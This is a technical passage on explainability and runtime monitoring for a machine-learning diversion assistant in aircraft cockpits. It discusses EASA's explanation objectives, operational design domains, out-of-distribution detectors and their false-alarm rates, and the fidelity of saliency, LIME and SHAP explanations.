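EXP-13 covers what EASA calls the "level of abstraction", meaning how many arguments an explanation gives and in how much detail. One factor EASA wants the applicant to consider is the operator's general trust in the system, but high trust is a questionable reason to explain less. EASA observes that people who trust a system may accept fewer details, while people with low trust may ask for more. That is probably true, but a pilot who trusts the assistant too much is the most likely to accept a bad recommendation, and a less detailed explanation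 omits some of what could have prompted the pilot to check it.

Under EXP-14, operators should be able to adjust the level of detail where the system has such a setting. EASA describes three ways to adapt it: the designer fixes a default, the operator chooses a level in advance, or the system adjusts to the situation within limits set by the design. Automatic adjustment can make missing information ambiguous. If the display sometimes omits the age of a weather report to save space, a pilot who sees no age cannot tell whether the report is fresh or the display is saving space.

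### Before, during or after

EXP-15 requires the applicant to decide when explanations will be available, and under EXP-16 the operator can ask for an explanation or more detail. Some explanation takes place before the flight. In addition to what pilots learn in training, EASA suggests telling them how their own airline has customised the system. For example, if the airline has set the assistant to give more weight to fuel cost, the pilot should know that before the assistant recommends anything.

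During the flight, EASA wants information to come before an action that affects how the flight proceeds. In its example, the crew should know before a system lowers the undercarriage, because the extended wheels change the aircraft's performance and an unannounced change could startle the crew. The more an explanation concerns short-term tactics, the earlier EASA wants it. Strategic information with a long-term effect can come while the action is under way.

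Explanations can also come afterwards. The crew may have had no time for one earlier, or may ask for one later to complete their understanding. The applicant may have another justified reason for the delay, or may design the system to explain its actions afterwards to keep the crew's picture of the situation up to date.

This scheme suits a system that acts. The diversion assistant only recommends, so the decision that matters is the pilot's. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, define timing by comparing the time of the explanation, *t*ᴇ, with the time of the thing it explains, *t*x. On that definition, reasons that appear five seconds after the recommendation come "after" it, yet they may still be in good time for the pilot. A useful requirement would therefore also refer to the pilot's deadline. If the pilot needs *r* seconds to read and consider the explanation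 and must decide by time *t*ᴅ, then

*t*ᴇ + *r* ≤ *t*ᴅ.

Sources use "post-hoc" in three senses. Leue and colleagues use it for an explanation that follows the event, Sheh and Monteath for one reconstructed from outside the decision process, and ISO/IEC (2025) for one that comes from analysing a model after its training or development. An explanation that appears before an action could therefore be post-hoc in the second and third senses. A requirement should state the intended meaning instead of using the term.

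Timing can also affect whether the content is true. "The runway at B is dry" may be correct at 14:05 and false at 14:20. The explanation therefore has to state the time of the report as part of its content, and changing the layout cannot make up for leaving it out.

### Finding out what people want to know

Under EASA's objectives, the company is responsible for finding out which claims its operators need. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, note that it is not always obvious which explanations will be useful, because autonomous systems may make surprising decisions. They describe an earlier study in which Taylor and others interviewed 16 stakeholders in the nuclear sector. The researchers presented scenarios, asked participants what information they would want, and compared the answers with how people explain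 things.

A scenario gives people something specific to respond to. A pilot asked "Should explanations be detailed?" will probably say yes, but might give a much more useful answer to "You have fuel for 50 minutes, A is closer, and the assistant recommends B. What do you want to know?" Sixteen interviews can reveal kinds of question that the designers had missed, but not how common each question is. People also do not always ask for the information that would expose an error; few pilots would think to ask whether the assistant had wrongly listed an airport as closed.

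Luckcuck and colleagues concentrate on two kinds of question, using the example of a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. An operator may ask why it went to waypoint C instead of waypoint B, and the rover can answer that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B. An inspector may ask why it cannot go to waypoint X. To answer that, the software has to try out the instruction internally and report what blocks it, in this case a rule about keeping a certain distance from the storage drums. The pilot's equivalents are "Why B and not A?" and "Why can't we use A?" To answer them, the assistant has to keep a record of the airports it rejected and why it rejected them.

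*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) reports a questionnaire that separates the need for an explanation from its content. The questionnaire describes household tasks in which a robot does something unexpected. Participants rated their surprise on a five-point scale, said whether they wanted an explanation, and then rated how useful they found several possible ones. EASA uses the same order, with EXP-10 before EXP-12. Household tasks differ greatly from a diversion with limited fuel, but the method would transfer.

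People's preferences between explanations are hard to interpret when content and presentation change together. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two small studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned the goal of an action. In the larger study, the researchers suggested that participants might have preferred these explanations because they were longer and more detailed. To find out whether pilots value the goal or just the extra words, an experimenter would have to keep the length the same.

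Idaho National Laboratory (2024), a US nuclear research centre, shows users a draft display of a model's results together with measures of the explanation's quality, such as its stability. It asks people with different expertise and positions how they interpret these, then revises both the measures and the display. This can reveal misreadings that nobody would mention in an interview, but it comes later, after the designers have chosen most of the content.

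### How other lists divide explanations

Several published lists set out what a good explanation needs, and they draw the line between content and presentation in different places. For the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four principles:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
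- Meaningful: the intended recipients understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when its confidence is high enough.

The principle of explanation sets no standard of quality, so the false line about runway margin would satisfy it. That line would probably also satisfy the principle of meaningfulness, and would fail only on accuracy. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. The assistant could be wrong to reject A and still explain accurately why it did so, and the pilot needs that accurate explanation in order to overrule it. The principle of knowledge limits goes beyond explanation because it also governs when the system should decline to answer.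 In one example, someone gives a bird classifier a picture of an apple, and the classifier should respond that it can't find a bird.

Phillips and colleagues treat presentation separately and call it "style". It consists of the level of detail, the format and the degree of interaction. A system may offer a fixed explanation, answer a user's queries, or hold a two-way conversation in which it also asks questions. They knew of no two-way systems in 2021, before chatbots became common. EXP-16 requires only that the assistant respond to requests. Phillips and colleagues do not list timing as an element of style, although it determines whether a pilot can use an explanation at all.

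ISO/IEC TS 6254 makes this distinction by defining an explanation as the expression, in a form people can understand, of either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a justification identifies grounds that would be sufficient for the decision, whether or not they played any part in it. "B has the longer runway margin" is a justification for recommending B, but the rationale was the notice that A was closed. Both count as explanations under this definition, so a specification for the cockpit assistant would have to explicitly require a rationale.

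ISO/IEC also accepts that an explanation for an end user may put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This makes some sense for people challenging a decision about themselves, such as loan applicants, who mainly want to know what they could change. But a pilot is checking the system for faults, and a less faithful explanation could include the clear but false line about the margin.

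Sheh and Monteath deliberately leave out presentation and classify explanations by the information behind them, using three dimensions. Source distinguishes true reasons from reconstructions. Depth can be illustrated with the wet runway at A. "Runway condition and weight mattered most" identifies the inputs that counted. "If the runway dried, the margin at A would rise to 600 metres" also explains how the model used one of them. "The training data held few landings on wet runways this short" goes back to how the model was made, which helps engineers predict where else it will go wrong. Scope separates explanations meant to justify a particular decision from those meant to teach how the system behaves more generally. For a pilot deciding between A and B, the statement about the drying runway is probably the most useful of these examples, because the pilot can ask the airport whether the runway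 is drying.

Leue and colleagues list nine requirements under a general demand for explainability. Two of these are presentation, which they compare to syntax, and content, which they compare to semantics. They note that timing could come under presentation, and that scope (whether an explanation covers one case or the whole system) could come under content. Other requirements cover the means of producing explanations, the models from which a system derives them, and whether people understand them. They tested the list on two invented traffic scenarios. In one, an ambulance driver receives a route through a junction and live pictures of the junction to check the route against.

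Leue and colleagues also propose defining an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps understanding. That would make "false explanation" a contradiction in terms, but regulators need the phrase because false explanations are among the things assessors look for. Provable correctness is also a demanding condition for a learned model, and few of today's explanations would meet it. Phillips and colleagues take a more practical approach, asking first whether there is an explanation and then whether it is accurate.

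The lists differ most in how they classify level of detail. Phillips and colleagues class it as style. ISO/IEC lists completeness and depth as properties of what the audience needs, separately from forms such as text or pictures. Leue and colleagues split it, putting the amount of information under presentation and its completeness under content. The classification matters in practice because designers who treat detail as presentation may feel free to adjust it late in a project, when nobody is checking claims against the model any more.

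### Whether shortening changes the content

Shortening a true explanation can mislead readers, even though every claim that remains is still true. Pilots reasonably assume that a display would show anything unusual, so leaving out an exception can lead them to believe that there is none.

Suppose the full explanation for B reads: "Dry runway, margin 1,400 metres. This prediction does not apply to slush, and the forecast for your arrival is sleet." A designer shortens it to "Dry runway, margin 1,400 metres". The short version contains nothing false, but a pilot will expect the margin to hold on arrival, when the prediction may not be valid. The omission changes the message as much as a false figure would. Phillips and colleagues report a rule from earlier research that trade-offs between simplicity and completeness must not obscure a system's key limitations.

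Colour can add a judgement that is not in the model's output. Suppose the assistant calculates a 94 per cent chance that the aircraft will stop on the runway at A, and the display turns green and reads "safe" above 90 per cent. The word "safe" reflects a judgement by whoever chose the threshold about how much risk is acceptable. At 94 per cent, the aircraft would run off the end in about one landing in 17. The same green would cover everything from a 90 per cent chance of stopping to 99.9 per cent, although the risk of an overrun is a hundred times higher at the lower figure.

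The designers could argue for colour because pilots have always read coloured gauges and a colour is quicker to read than a number. This is a good argument where engineers have established a limit and pilots know what it is. If training has taught the crew that green means "at least 90 per cent", the colour is imprecise but not false, although it would still be false to label the reading "safe". The threshold needs the same justification as any other claim on the display.

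Urgency is the best reason for cutting detail. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that a less detailed explanation may be appropriate in an emergency, because people could use the time saved on reading to avert the danger. Phillips and colleagues give the example of the American weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which combines an instruction with a two-word reason. They add that such an explanation might score poorly for accuracy because it leaves out why the forecasters issued the warning. It would be better to call it incomplete, since it gives readers no false beliefs and tells them what they need to know to take shelter.

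An emergency can also change which claims matter. If smoke fills the cabin, 25 more minutes in the air may be worse than a short runway, so the pilot needs to know whether the aircraft can stop at A rather than which airport offers the best balance. The display should then show A's 250-metre margin, its wet surface and the possible error in the prediction first. A trimmed version of the normal explanation might keep the reasons for B and leave out these facts about A.

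Training can cover facts that stay the same from flight to flight, so the display need not repeat them. If every prediction assumes full braking, for example, pilots can learn that once. The display must still show facts that change, such as the age of a weather report or the presence of slush, when they apply.

A shorter explanation is therefore acceptable if pilots, using what they already know, reach the same answers from it as from the full one on the points that could change their decision. A company could test this by showing each version to a different group of pilots and asking both groups whether they would still go to B if sleet began to fall. If the answers differ, the designers have changed content that affects the decision, even if they meant only to tidy the display.

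The requirement should then set a minimum set of claims that every summary must include, and leave the rest to designers. Specialists may each want to add a caveat to this set, which could bring the page back to 400 words. EXP-12's relevance test helps limit these additions by excluding any claim that could not change the pilot's assessment. If the necessary claims still take longer to read than the situation allows, the company has to provide the explanation earlier or stop relying on the pilot to catch errors in that situation, because better presentation will not solve the problem.

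### Rewriting "the system shall be explainable"

A company could replace this sentence with the requirements below for the pilot who uses the diversion assistant. The figures are invented, and a real company would have to derive its own from an analysis of the crew's task and from trials.

Content:

- C1. With each recommendation, the assistant shall state the predicted landing distance, runway length and margin for every airport within reach.
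- C2. For each prediction, it shall state the wind and runway condition that the model used, with the source and time of each report.
- C3. It shall state the reason that decided the recommendation. If it excluded an airport before comparing margins, it shall name that airport and give the ground for excluding it.
- C4. It shall state how large the error in each predicted distance may be, and whether any input lies outside the operational design domain.

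Presentation:

- P1. Within two seconds of a recommendation, the assistant shall show the items in C1 to C4 for the recommended airport and the nearest alternative on one page, along with any exclusions.
- P2. In simulator trials, at least 95 per cent of qualified pilots shall correctly report the margin, the assumed runway condition and the deciding reason within 15 seconds of seeing the page.
- P3. No setting by the pilot or the airline, and no automatic adjustment, shall remove these items.
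- P4. The pilot shall be able to call up the remaining details with a single action.
- P5. Colour may accompany a figure but shall not replace it.
- P6. When a new report changes an item, the assistant shall update the page within five seconds and mark the change.

Engineers can check the content requirements against recorded inputs and calculations without a pilot. The trials in P2 need pilots, but they would work equally well if the figures shown were made up, so a good result is no evidence that the assistant's reasons are true.

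## How an explanation states the model's limits

Under requirement C4, the diversion assistant must state whether any input lies outside the model's operational design domain. To comply, the manufacturer has to define that domain, build a monitor that detects when a flight leaves it, and decide what pilots should do then.

A line such as "not valid on slush" is a start, but a pilot needs more than a list of forbidden conditions. The assistant's manual might describe the model's scope like this:

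- Task: the model predicts the landing distance of this aircraft type, with all brakes working, so that the crew can compare diversion airports.
- Operating conditions: dry or wet runway, landing weight of 45 to 70 tonnes, temperature of −10 to 40 °C, tailwind of up to 10 knots.
- Known weak region: on wet runways with a tailwind above 5 knots, errors in tests reached 400 metres.
- Outside these limits: disregard the predicted distance and use the airline's landing tables.

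The task description has to mention the brakes because the model has no input for them. If a brake fails, the weight, wind, temperature and runway condition can all stay within limits while the predicted distance is far too short. No check on the inputs would detect this, so the crew has to know that the prediction is valid only when the brakes work.

An explanation can easily leave out the conditions in which a model performs poorly, because good average results hide them. Suppose 1 per cent of landings are on a wet runway with a tailwind above 5 knots, and the model's error exceeds 100 metres in 30 per cent of those. These landings add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate of large errors, so the model can still meet a requirement to stay under 100 metres in 99 per cent of landings. A pilot landing in those conditions could not infer the 30 per cent rate from the overall figure.

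The last item has to name something the crew can do. "Use with caution" does not help anyone choose between two airports.

### Where the system works and where the model does

The idea of an operational design domain (ODD) came from the car industry (Kaakai, Adibhatla et al., 2023, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*). EASA adapted it for aviation and added a second term, the operational domain (OD), for the conditions in which the whole system should work. The ODD applies to the learned model inside that system. Under objective DA-03, the applicant defines the ODD's parameters and traces each one to the matching OD parameter, if there is one. Some ODD parameters have no match. For example, blur from a vibrating camera matters a great deal to a model that processes images, but would not normally appear among an aircraft's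 operating limits.

The ODD is often narrower than the OD, because engineers can restrict the model to conditions in which it performs well enough. The assistant's OD could include slush if the assistant switches to the landing tables in those conditions. A pilot who knew only the assistant's general limits would see that slush is permitted and might rely on a figure from the model. The display must therefore show which method produced each distance. EASA also allows the ODD to be wider than the OD in exceptional cases, if that improves the model. For example, engineers might include landings at 45 °C so that predictions at 40 °C do not depend on the few points at the edge of the data.

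EASA wants specialists to review the ODD's parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other. It offers limited guidance on how to derive them from the system's operating assumptions, so Werner proposes a step-by-step framework for doing this. The framework produced a more detailed ODD for a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks than others had defined for the same use. The added detail gives a monitor more to check, but someone still has to show that the extra parameters affect the model's errors.

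The training data cover a third region, which may match neither domain. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find the runway in pictures taken during landing. They compared a published set of 12,212 synthetic training images with an operational design domain that fixed, among other things, the aircraft's position and angles on approach. Only 64 per cent of the images fell inside this domain, and the researchers discarded the rest before training.

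Operating a model is more dangerous when its operational design domain (ODD) includes conditions that the data do not cover. Dividing weight, temperature and wind into ten bands each, and runway condition into dry and wet, gives 2,000 combinations. Fifty thousand recorded landings would average 25 per combination, but landings cluster around ordinary conditions. There might be none for a 69-tonne aircraft on a wet runway at 38 °C with a tailwind, although each value is within the manual's limits.

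Good coverage does not guarantee a correct output either. Dario and colleagues use "model scope" for the set of inputs on which a particular model is right, which can include unfamiliar inputs and exclude familiar ones. Nobody can observe the boundary of this set in flight, because that would require already knowing the correct output.

| Region | What determines it | A landing outside it |
|---|---|---|
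| Operational domain | The manufacturer's decision about where the assistant may be used | A grass runway |
| ODD | The engineers' decision about where to use the model | A runway with slush |
| Training coverage | The landings in the data | 69 tonnes, wet runway, 38 °C, tailwind |
| Model scope | What the trained model gets right | Any landing with an unacceptable error |

### Monitoring inputs and outputs

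Under EXP-05, the system should be able to monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". Checking the range is simple if the aircraft measures the parameter. In the runway experiment, the ODD required clear daylight and good weather, but the monitor could check only the aircraft's position and angles because the data set contained no weather information. An explanation that read "inside the ODD" would have covered conditions that the monitor had not checked. A company should list the conditions that its monitor covers and tell the crew which ones they have to check themselves.

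"Distribution" can refer to one flight or to many. For a single flight, the monitor can check whether the combination of inputs resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the input is out-of-distribution. Across a fleet, engineers can check whether the mix of conditions has changed since training. EASA calls this change drift and wants companies to look for it in recorded data.

Drift can make a model inadequate without any flight leaving the ODD. Suppose large errors occur in 0.5 per cent of dry landings and 3 per cent of wet ones. With 10 per cent of landings on wet runways, the overall rate is 0.75 per cent. If the airline then moves its aircraft to a rainy region where 60 per cent of landings are wet, the rate rises to 2 per cent and the model no longer meets its requirement. The crew of one flight can do little with this information, but the engineers can retrain the model or narrow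 its domain.

EXP-06 concerns the outputs, which should stay within the specified "performance boundaries". The assistant cannot measure its error before the aircraft has landed, but it can reject impossible predictions. An aircraft that touches down at 70 metres per second and slows by at most 4 metres per second each second needs at least 70² / (2 × 4), or about 610 metres, to stop, so a prediction of 500 metres must be wrong. This check would not catch a wrong prediction of 1,600 metres on slush, because 1,600 metres is an ordinary landing distance.

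Engineers can also compare predicted and actual distances after landing, but only at the airports that crews chose. If pilots reject airport A whenever its predicted margin looks short, the records will contain few tests of the model on short runways, where its errors matter most.

### Why checking each input separately fails

The simplest monitor checks each input separately against that input's limits, so it misses unusual combinations. Suppose the manufacturer adds approach speed to the model's inputs. Heavier aircraft approach faster, and the correlation between weight and speed in the training data is 0.9. The engineers standardise both values, so that 2 means two standard deviations above average. With limits of −3 and 3, a heavy, fast aircraft at (2, 2) passes, and so does a heavy, slow one at (2, −2). But a heavy aircraft should not be approaching that slowly, and most likely somebody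 entered the wrong weight or speed.

The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For a set of inputs **x**, measured from their average, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the inputs vary together, the squared distance is

*D*² = **x**ᵀ Σ⁻¹ **x**.

Here Σ has ones on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Its determinant is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so its inverse has 1/0.19 on the diagonal and −0.9/0.19 elsewhere. Multiplying out gives

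*D*² = (*x*² − 1.8*xy* + *y*²) / 0.19.

This is (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or about 4.2, at (2, 2) and (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or 80, at (2, −2).

The gap is large because the two values usually differ little. Their difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, so its standard deviation is about 0.45. At (2, −2) the difference is 4, roughly nine standard deviations. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, a share e^(−*D*²/2) of ordinary landings lies further out than a given point. This share is 12 per cent for the heavy and fast aircraft and about 4 in a billion billion for the heavy and slow one. A threshold of 9.2 on *D*² would reject the heavy and slow aircraft but only 1 per cent of ordinary landings.

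When there are only a few inputs, engineers can get much of this benefit from rules that a pilot can read. EASA notes that the permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another, so the ODD could set separate speed limits for each weight. A warning based on these limits would be easier to understand than "*D*² = 80".

The Mahalanobis distance works best when the data form a single cluster around their average. If half of the training landings took place near 0 °C and half near 35 °C, the distance is smallest at the average, 17.5 °C, where there are no data. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this problem by measuring the distance from a new input to the closest training examples. A density-based detector estimates how dense the training data are around the input and raises an alarm where they are sparse.

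### Detecting unfamiliar images

The assistant has only a few inputs, but a model that reads camera images has millions. Comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor way to judge whether they show similar scenes, since a slight camera movement changes nearly every pixel without changing the scene.

Engineers can compute a few general properties of each image. Dario and colleagues used brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fitted a distribution to each property across the training images and rejected any new image with an extreme value. The researchers chose this method, which checks the range of each property separately, for its simplicity.

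Feature-space detectors use the numbers, called features, that a neural network computes in its inner layers. These features tend to reflect shapes and objects more than individual pixels. Engineers record the features of the training images, then measure how far a new image's features lie from them, using the Mahalanobis distance or the nearest neighbours. Another method sorts the recorded features into clusters, draws a box around each, and raises an alarm when a new image's features fall outside every box. Several small boxes exclude many unusual combinations of features that one large box would accept.

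A strange feature can mean that the image is unusual or that the network has misread an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues therefore class feature-based detectors as monitors of the model's scope and test whether they catch errors. The warning "Unfamiliar image" would be a false explanation if the camera had a normal view and the network had failed to recognise it.

A high density estimate is weak evidence that an image resembles the model's training data. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained density models on photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that the models assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on.

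### What theory and tests show

A detector of unusual inputs normally learns from ordinary examples, because nobody can collect every kind of unusual one. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), which develops the group's 2022 work, examines when this can succeed. It treats a problem as learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, can get as close as desired to the best achievable result. The paper derives a condition that any learnable detection problem must meet, and proves that in several settings no algorithm can succeed.

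Some unusual cases give the assistant the same inputs as ordinary ones, so no amount of training will let a detector separate them. For example, an airport may report a runway only as "wet" when it is also slippery with rubber deposits. The same ordinary data are also compatible with many kinds of unusual case, so a boundary that keeps out one kind may let in another.

Fang and colleagues add that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reports several positive results under a weaker definition, which allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case. This helps explain why detectors often work reasonably well, but it is less helpful to a certifier who wants to know in advance how many landings are enough. The theory doesn't rule out a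 useful detector for slush or fog, but it is a good reason to reject any claim that a detector will recognise anything unfamiliar. The company should name the conditions in which it tested the detector.

In the runway experiment, the model made errors, judged by a strict standard for locating the runway, on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic test images. Dario and colleagues tried three monitors, separately and together. The table shows shares of all test images, except in the last column, which is calculated from the other columns.

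| Monitor | Errors rejected | Correct results rejected | Errors accepted | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angles (ODD) | 4.6% | 15.9% | 15.6% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 16.1% | 21% |
| Model features | 4.0% | 6.6% | 16.2% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 10.5% | 24% |

Together the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but the share of errors among the images only fell from 20.2 per cent before rejection to 17.7 per cent after it. If images had been rejected at random, 20 per cent of those rejected would have been errors, and the ODD and image-property monitors hardly did better.

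The ODD monitor is meant to enforce the limits of the evidence, and it does so even when it rejects an image that the model would have read correctly. The image-property monitor did better on images that the researchers had deliberately spoiled. With the strongest noise, the model failed on 82 per cent of images and the monitor rejected every one. But the monitor also rejected almost every image with light noise, although the model still read 68 per cent of them correctly. With a medium "frosted" blur, the model failed on 39 per cent of images, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of those failures.

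These figures come from synthetic images and simple monitors, so they do not predict the false-alarm rate on an aircraft in service. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many usable results to be suitable for safety-critical work.

### Why most warnings can be false

Even a much better monitor can produce mostly false warnings if flights rarely leave the domain. Suppose 1 per cent of flights leave it, and a monitor gives a warning on 95 per cent of those flights and 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 flights, 100 leave the domain and 95 of those produce a warning. The other 9,900 produce 495 false warnings, so only 95 of the 590 warnings, or about 16 per cent, are true.

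In general, if a share *q* of flights is outside the domain, and the monitor has a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *a*, the share of true warnings is

*qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*a*).

In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to just under 1 per cent for half of the warnings to be true, and to about 0.1 per cent for nine in ten to be true.

A pilot who flies 400 times a year would see about 24 warnings, 20 of them false, if the monitor ran on every flight. The absence of a warning would be much more reliable, because only 5 of the 9,410 flights without a warning are outside the domain, about 1 in 1,900. But that figure depends on the 95 per cent detection rate, which the company can establish only for conditions it has tested.

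A prediction can be correct even when the warning about it is true. In the runway experiment, the model was correct on more than three-quarters of the images outside the limits on position and angle. The warning "landing distance wrong" would therefore be false in many of the 95 true cases, while "no test evidence for this landing distance" would be correct in all of them.

Adding monitors can make the problem worse. If two monitors like this one err independently and either can trigger a warning, they catch 99.75 per cent of the flights outside the domain, but only 9 per cent of their warnings are true. If both must agree, about 78 per cent of their warnings are true, but they miss almost 10 per cent of the flights outside the domain. In practice, the same odd but harmless input may well trigger both, so a company should test the monitors together instead of multiplying their individual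 error rates.

The manufacturer can also use a plain rule instead of a statistical detector where a rule is enough. If the airport reports slush and the operational design domain (ODD) excludes it, the aircraft is outside the domain unless the report is wrong. This warning should look different from one about an unusual combination of inputs. Otherwise, pilots who have seen 20 false alarms from the statistical detector might dismiss the slush warning too.

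### What the warning should give the pilot

Under EXP-19, operators should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action. EASA suggests no means of compliance for EXP-05, EXP-06, EXP-18 or EXP-19. Its guidance for collaborative systems at Level 2B is more specific about faults. In abnormal situations, such a system should identify whether it has stopped working, is giving inappropriate output, or is relying on unreliable information. It should then communicate the cause, a way to resolve the problem, and the consequences. Pilots using the diversion assistant would need much the same information, although it is only at Level 1B.

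For slush, the warning could read: "B: slush reported 14:20. Model not tested on slush. Do not use 1,600 m. Use landing tables." In keeping with NIST's "knowledge limits" principle, the assistant should also withdraw its recommendation of B, because it was based on a margin that is no longer supported.

A better warning for the heavy and slow aircraft would be "Weight 69 t and approach speed 118 kt rarely occur together. Check both entries." The pilot can do that in seconds. If the warning reads only "input out of distribution", the pilot has nothing to check. Some image detectors cannot identify a cause. In that case, the warning should state that the monitor found no specific cause and direct the crew to the fall-back.

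Stating the cause also lets pilots combine the warning with what they already know. Suppose a pilot using the statistical monitor has heard reports of sleet and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that conditions are outside the domain. If the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, a warning raises that chance to 89 per cent, compared with 16 per cent after a warning on an ordinary night. The display should therefore not print "16 per cent likely", because that figure would be badly wrong on some of the nights when the warning matters most. The model's own confidence figure cannot replace the warning, because it can stay high outside the conditions in which engineers measured it.

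Before it recommends an airport, the assistant should compare the forecast for the time of arrival with its operational design domain (ODD), and it should keep checking new reports on the way there. It can then warn of slush at airport B while the aircraft still has enough fuel to turn back to airport A.

EXP-18 calls for training and instructions on how to handle the possible results of monitoring, which are not limited to "inside" and "outside". If B has sent no runway report for two hours, the monitor cannot determine whether the surface is still dry, and the crew could take a blank space on the display to mean that it is. The assistant should show "runway condition unknown", and the procedure should have the crew ask the airport for a report or calculate the landing distance for the worst surface they could reasonably expect.

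## How to tell whether an explanation matches the model

Even when both runways lie within the model's limits, the pilot needs to know why the assistant recommends B. The display might read, "The wet surface adds 350 metres at A." EXP-17 calls for this explanation to be valid, but Issue 02 suggests no means of compliance, and as of autumn 2026 EASA had not adopted a later text that provides one. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking, bases the coming rules on Issue 02. The specifications in NPA 2025-07 come with means of compliance, but only in draft. For now, a company has to decide what makes an explanation valid and how to show that it is.

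### Fidelity, correctness and plausibility

An explanation has fidelity if its claims about the model match what the model does. It is correct about the world if its claims about aircraft and runways are true, and plausible if the reader finds it believable. An explanation can have some of these properties and lack others.

Suppose the crews in the training data braked harder whenever they had a tailwind. The model could then learn that a tailwind shortens the landing, when in fact it lengthens it. If the model takes 100 metres off its prediction for an 8-knot tailwind, the explanation "The tailwind shortens the landing by 100 metres" has fidelity, even though it is false about the aircraft. This explanation is useful because a pilot would recognise the false claim and see that something is wrong with the prediction. The explanation "The tailwind adds 150 metres" agrees with physics but would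 hide the fault.

Pilots would probably prefer the misleading explanation if the company asked them to rate both, and it would also match the landing tables better. The company can test fidelity only by comparing the explanation with the model itself. EXP-17 is of little use to the pilot unless "valid" includes fidelity.

### How the common methods work

Under EXP-03, the applicant should identify and document the methods that satisfy the needs for explanation. EASA takes its examples from a 2021 project with the company Daedalean on neural networks that process images. To explain a whole network, engineers can visualise its filters, generate images from it, or search for the inputs that activate parts of it most strongly. To explain one output, they can use a local approximation, a picture of the network's activations or a saliency map. EASA calls this list illustrative and lets applicants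 use the same methods for operators' explanations. It also suggests, under EXP-12, that an explanation might give "the weight given to each factor", but each method defines that weight differently.

To make a basic saliency map, software takes one output of the network, such as its score for "runway" in a camera image, and computes the derivative of that score with respect to each pixel. The derivative is how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The pixels with the largest derivatives, ignoring sign, appear brightest on the map. The map therefore shows only how the score responds to tiny changes in this image. It does not show that the network recognised the runway markings, though a reader who sees them light up will probably think so. Derivatives are also awkward to use for the landing-distance model. Sensitivities of 20 metres per tonne and 60 metres per knot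 have no common scale, and an input that records the runway as either wet or dry cannot change by a tiny amount.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), approximates a model locally, around a single input. It creates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a simple surrogate model, usually a weighted sum of a few input features, to the results. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. Presenting them as one implies that the real model behaves roughly like the surrogate near this input.

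An explanation fitted to a model's predictions around one input can depend heavily on the range of inputs used for the fit. Suppose a model ignores tailwinds up to 5 knots and adds 60 metres to its prediction for each knot above that. The current tailwind is 4 knots. A straight line fitted to winds within 1 knot of that has a slope of zero, which suggests that tailwind has no effect. A line fitted with equal weights to winds within 5 knots has a slope of about 21 metres per knot, although the model only ever adds 0 or 60 metres per knot. If the tailwind rose to 9 knots, the model's prediction would grow by 240 metres, while the narrow fit implies no increase and the wide fit implies about 105 metres.

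SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides a prediction among the inputs using the Shapley value, a rule for sharing the gains of cooperation among players in a game. Software starts from a reference case, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. The order can affect the result, so it averages over all orders. For input *i* among *n* inputs, the Shapley value is

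*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* have their actual values.

Suppose a reference aircraft needs 1,400 metres on a dry runway and the actual aircraft, which is heavier, needs 1,600. A wet surface multiplies either figure by 1.22, so the actual aircraft needs about 1,950 metres in the wet, 550 more than the reference aircraft in the dry. Changing the surface from dry to wet adds about 306 metres if the surface changes before the weight, and 350 if it changes after. The surface's Shapley value is the average, 328 metres, and the weight gets the remaining 222. But if the runway dried out, the predicted distance would fall by 350 metres. A display that took its figure from SHAP would understate the effect of drying, even though the software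 had computed the Shapley value correctly.

The amount attributed to weight also depends on the reference weight. If each tonne adds 20 metres, a 69-tonne aircraft's weight adds 240 metres compared with a 57-tonne reference and 480 metres compared with a 45-tonne one. A pilot needs to know the reference weight to interpret "Weight adds 240 metres".

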